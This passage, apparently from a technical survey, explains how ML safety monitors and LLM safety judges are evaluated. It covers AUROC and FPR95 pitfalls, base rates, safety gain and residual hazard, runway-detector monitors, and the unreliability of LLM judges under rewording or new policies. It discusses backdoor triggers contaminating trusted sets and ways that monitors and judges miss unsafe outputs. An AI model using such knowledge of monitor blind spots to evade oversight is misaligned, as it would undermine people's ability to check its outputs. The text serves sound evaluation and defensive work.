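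For example, suppose the network that reads only the hospital marker on chest X-rays labels those from hospital A "pneumonia" and those from hospital B "healthy". A developer builds the trusted set from the X-rays it labels correctly, which are mostly of sick patients from A and healthy ones from B. When a patient with pneumonia arrives at B, the network labels the X-ray "healthy" because of the marker. Its activations may look just like those for the healthy patients in the trusted set, so the monitor accepts the result.

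Keenan and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by adding images with the backdoor trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of their method and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic version. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method could therefore tolerate a few bad examples, but in the X-ray case nearly every trusted image could share the fault.

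A correct answer is not enough to qualify a case for the trusted set. If covering or swapping the markers on the X-rays changes the network's answers, its activations on the original images are a poor baseline for normal activity.

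## Measuring whether a monitor works

Any of these detectors becomes a monitor once a developer chooses a cut-off and lets it reject inputs or outputs while the model is in use. A monitor can accept a wrong output, which is a missed error, or reject a correct one, which is a false alarm. A stricter cut-off usually reduces missed errors but increases false alarms.

### The usual scores

Researchers most often report the AUROC, which summarises performance across every cut-off. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors the monitor catches against the share of correct outputs it rejects.

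A monitor in use has only one cut-off, so many papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. The cut-off is set so that the monitor catches 95% of the cases it should flag, and FPR95 is the share of all other cases that it also flags.

The same metric name can refer to different measurements. *Average of Pruning* (2023) explains that researchers use AUROC and FPR95 to evaluate detection of both a model's errors and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs, although the two tasks count different cases. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers on OOD detection define FPR95 in opposite ways. Some set the cut-off to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report how many familiar ones the detector flags. Others set it to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report how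 many unfamiliar ones the detector misses.

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC is 0.91, and its FPR95 is 61% under the first definition and 25% under the second.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a developer can find a good cut-off in advance. A standard OOD benchmark mixes ordinary test images from the dataset a network was trained on with images from another dataset. Researchers often choose a new cut-off for each pair of datasets, but a monitor in use needs one cut-off for all its inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the ODIN detector with a single cut-off that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images.

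| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.991 | 4.3% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.979 | 11.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.899 | 50.9% |

The detector missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of about 0.9. A cut-off chosen for house numbers would have brought both error rates to 18.5%, but a developer can't tune a monitor to unfamiliar images that nobody has collected yet.

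### Base rates

The share of errors a monitor catches and the share of correct outputs it wrongly rejects don't depend on how common errors are, but the share of its alarms that are real does. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. It raises 90 alarms for errors and 495 for the 9,900 correct outputs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

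The table shows the same monitor with more errors and with fewer.

| Errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

The AUROC could be identical in all three rows. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when the cases of interest are rare, and considers the area under the precision-recall curve more suitable. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of errors the monitor catches.

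A monitor with a low real share can still be useful. In the middle row, errors fall from 1% of all outputs to about 0.1% of the accepted ones. If a specialist needs five minutes to check each alarm, the 585 alarms take 49 hours, or about half an hour for each error caught. That may be worthwhile for a hospital, but a pilot with a few seconds to respond can't check an alarm.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculated the false-alarm rate above which acting on a monitor's alarms does more harm than good. For two robot-control models, these rates were 1.01% and 0.45%. The developers' usual target of 5% was therefore far too high, and on new data the monitors' false-alarm rates were higher still, at 7.25% and 7.04%.

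### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take the error rate into account. If every output is simply right or wrong and all errors matter equally, then for n outputs they are:

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

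availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's original error rate. If that rate is p, the monitor's detection rate is d and its false-alarm rate is q, the three measures are pd, p(1 − d) and (1 − p)q. In the example with 100 errors, they are 0.009, 0.001 and 0.0495.

Residual hazard is measured over all outputs, whereas the risk on a risk-coverage curve is the error rate among accepted outputs only. A monitor can therefore lower residual hazard just by rejecting more outputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing by all outputs when averaging over many cut-offs, because the older average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For a single cut-off, an assessor should look at both numbers.

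The general versions of the three measures also cover errors that differ in severity. Reading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less dangerous than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Let S be a score for the safety of everything that happens after an output, and M a score for how well the system does its job. Then

safety gain = average of S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = average of S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

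availability cost = average of M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

The choice of scores can reverse the conclusion about whether a monitor works. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brakes relied on a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and most runs also included image damage such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detected box appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They scored the monitor first on individual images and then on accidents and driving time.

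| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor seemed to catch three-quarters of the errors with little downside. In the driving test, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Each run had 220 frames and ended at the first alarm, so one false alarm lost all the remaining driving time. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 220 frames is 89%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by defining false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any point in a safe sequence.

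False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that must choose an emergency landing zone from a photograph. When the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual zones, but about a third when judged on where the drone would actually land, because it sometimes rejected a good zone when there was no other.

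The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) stresses testing a monitor inside the system it protects. In a simulator, engineers can replay the same scenario with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the times it intervenes unnecessarily.

### Three monitors for the runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple versions of these measures to compare three monitors for their runway detector.

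The first monitor checks operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees either way. A real aircraft could get these values from satellite positioning and motion sensors. The operational design domain (ODD) also requires clear daylight, but the monitor doesn't check the weather because the data set has no weather records.

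The second monitor checks input statistics. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. The researchers fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and marked off the extremes at its ends. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls within these extremes.

The third monitor checks values in the network's last layer before the output against boxes drawn around normal values. The researchers built the boxes only from correct detections. Guérin and colleagues had found that leaving out misclassified training examples raised a similar monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

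The first experiment tested the monitors on the 2,212 ordinary test images. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
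| Input statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Network internals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Conditions and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and internals | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Statistics and internals | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

(The detector's reported recall of 78.1% implies errors on at least 21.9% of these images, since each shows exactly one runway. The published figures therefore don't quite agree, but the gap is too small to change the comparison.)

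Using all three monitors reduced the share of images that led to an error from 20.2% to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because each one added to the safety gain. They also conclude that the system would reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

The monitors look less effective in the last column. Together they rejected 40.8% of the images, but only 24% of those rejections were real errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut the residual hazard to 12.0%, not much worse than the 10.5% the monitors achieved. Only the internals monitor was clearly better than chance on its own, with errors making up 38% of its rejections. Adding the statistics monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make the accepted images more reliable.

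This comparison is slightly unfair to the conditions monitor, which is meant to keep the detector within its approved limits whether or not the detector would have been right. But an assessor who read only that monitoring had halved the residual hazard would judge the monitoring far too favourably.

### Why the ranking changed on damaged images

In the second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three levels. They left the position data unchanged, so the conditions monitor could not detect the damage, and they compared only the other two monitors. These are some of the results, as shares of all images.

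| Damage | Error rate | Statistics: errors caught | Statistics: correct results rejected | Internals: errors caught | Internals: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Brightness, high | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Noise, high | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

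On ordinary images, the internals monitor had the best balance of errors caught and correct results lost. On most of the damaged sets, the statistics monitor caught far more errors. Brightness and noise directly change the properties it measures, so it rejected every image in two of these rows. It did much worse on medium frosted blur, which evidently changed those properties too little.

Dario and colleagues say the internals monitor is weak because it depends on the detector, so damage that disrupts the detector also disrupts the values the monitor reads. The noise results point to a more specific problem. Under heavy noise, the monitor rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones, so an alarm made it more likely that the detector was right. The monitor examines values for each box the detector draws, and heavy noise probably made the detector miss many runways altogether,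 leaving the monitor with nothing to examine.

Dario and colleagues accept the statistics monitor's many false alarms in these conditions because such damage is rare. That is reasonable for damaged images. If heavy fog affected 1% of images and the monitor wrongly rejected 66.6% of those (the measured figure), its overall false-alarm rate would rise only from 15.0% to 15.5%. But the rarity of damage doesn't justify the original 15.0%, because those false alarms occur on ordinary images.

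### Errors or unfamiliarity

The two experiments reflect a disagreement about what a monitor is for. Guérin and colleagues argue that it should detect the model's errors. They regard an input's unfamiliarity as only a proxy for error, which researchers do not need when they can run the model on labelled examples and see where it is wrong.

To find out how well detecting unfamiliar images could substitute for detecting errors, researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They tested it with two networks on each of 27 data sets, which contained new kinds of object, damaged images, or images altered deliberately to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on familiar images, which the detector accepts by design. With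 damaged and deliberately altered images, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

Which monitors looked best also depended on what they were meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors on the same data. The box monitor caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor using an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

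On the precautionary view, a system should reject unfamiliar inputs even when the model happens to be right. A few correct answers in strange conditions are weak evidence that the model can cope with them. If a model gets 10 out of 10 foggy images right, its true error rate in fog could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Nobody can collect labelled examples of every strange condition in advance, so a monitor tested only on known errors may do badly on new ones.

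This view is most convincing when rejection is safe and unfamiliar inputs are rare. It is much weaker for the drone, where rejecting a good landing zone can cause an accident.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes a third position, based on the model's reasons. It calls an input "out of model scope" if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its predictions have been shown to rely on, and recommends discarding the prediction. Guérin and colleagues use almost the same phrase for inputs on which the model is wrong. A correct prediction made without the usual features would therefore be accepted under their definition but discarded under the first, so an assessor needs to ask which definition a developer used.

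Measuring errors seems the right way to judge whether a monitor improves safety, because errors cause the harm. Developers can both measure errors and reject unfamiliar inputs as a precaution, as Dario and colleagues did, provided they report the correct results this rejects and justify that loss separately.

### What OOD detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Methods based on activations test whether the network represents the input unusually, and those based on confidence test whether the network is unsure which label to choose.

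A network learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them similarly. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A network's confidence does not reliably show whether an input is familiar. The network may be unsure about a familiar photograph because it contains several objects, and it can be confident about something it has never seen. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. With cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

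One way to measure how much a better detection formula could help is to train a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gives it information that no real detector has. On the hardest test, even with the largest network, this classifier had an error (1 minus the AUROC) of more than 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. Another remedy, training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images, improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on damaged images by over 10%.

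Despite these results, the detectors may still be useful as monitors, because a confidence score that misses unfamiliar inputs may still find errors. Gogulapati (2026) found support for this in *ShiftGuard*, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Softmax confidence detected the network's errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for a simple distance between activations. Combining the distance with two confidence measures gave 0.881, worse than softmax confidence alone. The test used one network and only familiar images, so it doesn't show whether distance would help when conditions change.

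### A fair test

These problems suggest a procedure that a developer can follow and an assessor can check.

1. List the threats the monitor must catch, such as operation outside the ODD, damaged images, new kinds of object and errors on familiar inputs. Collect labelled examples of each, and keep some kinds of unfamiliar input away from the people who build the monitor.
2. Use separate data to train the model, fit the monitor, choose the cut-off and run the final test. Split the data by runway, hospital or chemical family, not at random.
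3. Fix one cut-off before the final test and use it for every threat. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two ways to choose it on held-out data: find the best balance of precision and recall, or use conformal prediction to guarantee a minimum recall. The second is better when a missed event costs much more than a false alarm.
4. Run the model, record its actual errors, and calculate the three measures separately for each threat. Then weight them by how often each threat should occur in use.
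5. Compare the monitor with a plain confidence cut-off and with random rejection, each rejecting the same share of outputs.
6. If the output controls a machine, replay whole scenarios with and without the monitor.

Gogulapati's experiment shows how to carry out the second and third steps. It used 45,000 images to train the network and 2,000 to choose the best version. It then used 1,000 to define normal activations, 1,000 to fit the combined scores and list possible cut-offs, 1,000 to choose among those cut-offs, and 10,000 for the final test. The aim was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images. The chosen cut-off for one confidence measure accepted 84.8% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05%.

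The experiment considered 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, and corrected for the chance that one of them would look good by luck. If a single cut-off chosen in advance accepts 250 images with no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1.2%. After correcting for 315 candidates, the same result only supports a limit of 3.4%. With 250 images for choosing the cut-off, neither the distance score nor its combination with confidence could meet the 5% target.

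Realistic error rates also make testing slow. To measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 100 errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, finding them means labelling about 10,000 outputs. The developer can save work by gathering errors from other sources and measuring the detection rate on those. The false-alarm rate is then measured on ordinary outputs, and the two are combined with the real error rate. But the gathered errors must resemble the ones that occur in use. A monitor that catches 90% of errors on artificially fogged images may catch far fewer on images taken on a clear day.

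## Language models as safety judges

A developer testing a chatbot may collect 50,000 answers to risky requests, and an LLM judge can label them all as safe or unsafe in hours. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) observes that no simple automatic check can determine whether an answer is safe, so safety evaluation at this scale depends almost entirely on such judges. A reported unsafe rate of 3% usually means that a judge flagged 3% of the model's answers.

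### From policy to verdict

The developer gives the judge a prompt containing a safety policy, the user's request and the model's answer, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. If the system being judged is an agent, which carries out tasks using tools, the prompt contains a record of its actions instead of an answer. A short program then extracts the verdict from the judge's output. It can also compare the probabilities that the judge assigned to "safe" and "unsafe" to produce a confidence score.

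Alloula and colleagues' policy requires the judge to identify the sensitive topic, if any, and how severe the content is, then apply the rule for that combination. For example, a statement that women have historically faced discrimination belongs to the category "violence and hate", but the policy treats it as safe because it is neutral information. A judge can fail by misunderstanding the text, or by understanding it but applying a different rule from the policy's.

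Some judges are general-purpose models. Others, often called guards, are trained specifically to classify content. A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes.

### The "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four guards with human labels on 6,642 answers. The researchers got these answers by trying several ways to make four language models comply with harmful requests. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

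The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one test condition, the HarmBench classifier, a guard model, correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off between safe and harmful would not have helped much. Another guard, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers across conditions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

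Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the guards had accuracies of 51–59%, which fell to 17–30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the people.

In the audit, people labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged every harmless answer in the audit, and the plain refusals that make up most of a model's output in such tests were largely missing. For example, a judge that is right about all of 900 plain refusals and half of 100 difficult answers is 95% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the difficult answers, which are the kind the audit measured. The audit also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

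The paper swaps two percentages, giving the 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the 6,642 total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The corrected figures make StrongREJECT look worse, because people agreed with only about one in five of its flags in this sample.

Answers that are hard to judge can also largely determine a safety result, even when they are rare. Researchers often collect many answers to each request and count the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them, so occasional false alarms add up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for this by multiplying each method's success rate at producing harmful answers by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one comparison, the method that had seemed most effective became the least effective after this correction.

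The four guards date from around 2024, and one was built on Llama 2. The audit is good evidence against relying on those guards for this kind of test, but weaker evidence about current general-purpose models.

### Better results, and how to read them

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports much higher agreement for GPT-4o mini, which matched human labels on 93% of 200 answers. The researchers selected 100 answers that the model had classed as unsafe and 100 that it had classed as safe. Two people labelled them without seeing the model's verdicts, then settled their disagreements.

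| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 |

The judge seems to have caught 99 of 112 unsafe answers, a sensitivity of 88%. But the researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and passed answers, and most real collections contain far more passed ones. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 answers and its verdicts are as reliable as in the table. About 1,188 of the flagged answers are unsafe, and so are about 1,144 (13%) of the 8,800 passed answers. The true unsafe rate is then 23%, nearly twice the reported 12%, and the judge has caught only about half of the unsafe answers. The 13% is uncertain, because 13 errors in 100 are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 21%, but even 7% would mean about 600 missed answers.

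Agreement is also easy to achieve when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each class 95% of answers as safe at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and a person on 185 answers in English, Chinese or a mixture of both. That is a strong result, although only one person labelled the answers. In the same study, two judges agreed on 95.2% of answers, but their kappa was 0.67.

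Results are less encouraging for subtler harms. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts assessed 100 counselling dialogues for harm to the client. The judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge flagged more than 90% of the dialogues the experts considered harmful, so many of its disagreements must have been false alarms.

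### The direction of errors and the value of confidence

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guards on the same items from seven collections, about 200 from each, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The table gives results for four of the general-purpose models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Expected calibration error |
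|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | Not available |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

A developer who wants to avoid missing harm might reasonably prefer Gemma to the more accurate GPT-5.4 mini. OLMo has the lowest calibration error of the three models with a score but misses more than half of the harmful items, so good calibration alone doesn't make a judge safe to use.

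All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Sending the least confident verdicts to people lowered the error rate on the remaining verdicts for every model, by varying amounts. The guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more harm of kinds their documentation didn't cover.

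Guards also differ in how reliable their confidence is. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had an average calibration error of 0.0875. The paper also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. This count is useful to developers who plan to send only doubtful cases to human reviewers, because those errors would go unreviewed.

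### Rewording the policy

A judge's verdict should depend on the policy's meaning, not on its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with records of agents' actions. They changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle to a section at the front. They used a rewording only if three people agreed that it preserved the meaning in six respects, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

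A judge model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt three times and subtracted this variation from the changes they found after rewording it. A negative result means rewording changed fewer verdicts than rerunning did. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe.

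| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra changes, all rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The study's headline figure is 9.1%, for DeepSeek. Gemini's figure was 10.4% after changes to sentence structure, but many of its outputs were malformed and unusable. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge classed the refusal as unsafe every time under the original policy, but as safe once an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

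Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Their numbers don't really support this. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and only one of more than 500 changes went in the wrong direction, so the judges were clearly using the policy. But an extra 9% of changed verdicts is still enough to alter a comparison between two agents whose unsafe rates differ by a few points.

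For the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rerunning the same prompt changed just as many verdicts as rewording the policy, so random variation seems a better explanation for the changes than the wording. Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate the model "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent policies. The developer could reduce the random variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

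A judge that does well with one policy may not do well with another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges in the main test, but the most affected when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a different policy.

### New information and new definitions

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on 194 English prompts they had written. The prompts contained slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably missing from the judges' training data because it ended around then. Adding a short explanation of the slang or event raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm, so a developer can keep a judge somewhat up to date by adding a glossary to its prompt. Explanations of regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the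 judges had already learned the terms in training.

Changing the definition of safety was much less successful. One new policy classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find help. Following these policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, but they changed about 5% on average.

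The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. Good agreement with people under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that a judge is applying the policy in its prompt, since it may be using similar limits learned in training. When the researchers kept the definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges made more than twice as many of the changes the new rules required. This suggests that they could understand the new rules but reverted to the old ones when asked to use the word "safe".

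A difference between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that judges readily follow a lenient policy. Weng and colleagues relaxed one policy throughout and counted how many verdicts moved in the expected direction, without checking whether each change was correct. Alloula and colleagues changed whether particular topics counted as safe or unsafe. Their result is more relevant to a hospital or bank with unusual rules, because such an institution's policy will differ from a general chatbot's on particular topics.

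### Languages and kinds of harm

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Some answers gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, and others responded to requests about obvious harms such as violence. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two judges.

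| Language | Alpha, advice and decisions | Alpha, obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| French | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| Arabic | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Farsi | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| Hindi | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Telugu | −0.04 | 0.42 |

(All the published figures for French and Farsi advice are identical, which suggests a copying error, but the pattern is the same in the other languages.)

On advice and decisions, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, even though their raw agreement was 74% to 79%. Most judges classed nearly everything as safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 classed most of it as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. The judges may have disagreed because the question "Is this response safe?" doesn't specify whether unlicensed financial advice counts as harm.

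A single judge could also give inconsistent verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed the Hindi translation of an answer as unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that this judge was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true unsafe rate from the share of answers the judge flagged. Flags come from two sources, unsafe answers that the judge caught and safe ones that it wrongly flagged:

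flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of unsafe answers is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, about 933 of 10,000 answers are unsafe. The judge would correctly flag about 747 of those and wrongly flag about 453 of the 9,067 safe ones, for a total of 1,200 flags, which matches the original 12%.

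If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the estimate falls to 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. At a specificity of 0.87, the estimate is negative, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. A small error in specificity changes the result a great deal because most answers are safe.

A developer should therefore report an interval as well as an estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reported both in a study of scientific peer review. Its judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 pairs of similar comments and 91 of 94 pairs of dissimilar ones. The researchers drew new random samples of papers and new error rates consistent with those counts, applied the correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

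The correction can be badly wrong if a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model and uses them to correct results for another. Suppose models A and B both give unsafe answers 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for A but 0.90 for B, perhaps because B's refusals are wordier. The judge flags 12.5% of A's answers and 17% of B's. If the developer corrects both figures with A's error rates, the estimates are 10% for A and 16% for B.

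Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when a judge marks exam answers as right or wrong, its error rates can differ between the models that wrote them. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for another's with the same judge. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of 1 percentage point into one of about 11. In one comparison, sharing error rates between models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring this divisor separately for every model before relying on a corrected comparison.

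### Testing against a limit

An assessor may only need to know whether the unsafe rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It uses a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge, and a large set labelled only by the judge.

Let t be the highest acceptable unsafe rate, s the judge's sensitivity, and f its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

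t′ = f + (s − f)·t

The model passes if the flagged rate in the large set is below a stricter threshold:

c = t′ − 1.645·√[ t′(1 − t′)/n + t²·s(1 − s)/n_u + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/n_s ]

Here n is the number of answers in the large set, and n_u and n_s are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for random variation in the large set, in the estimated sensitivity and in the estimated false-alarm rate. With the factor 1.645, a model at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

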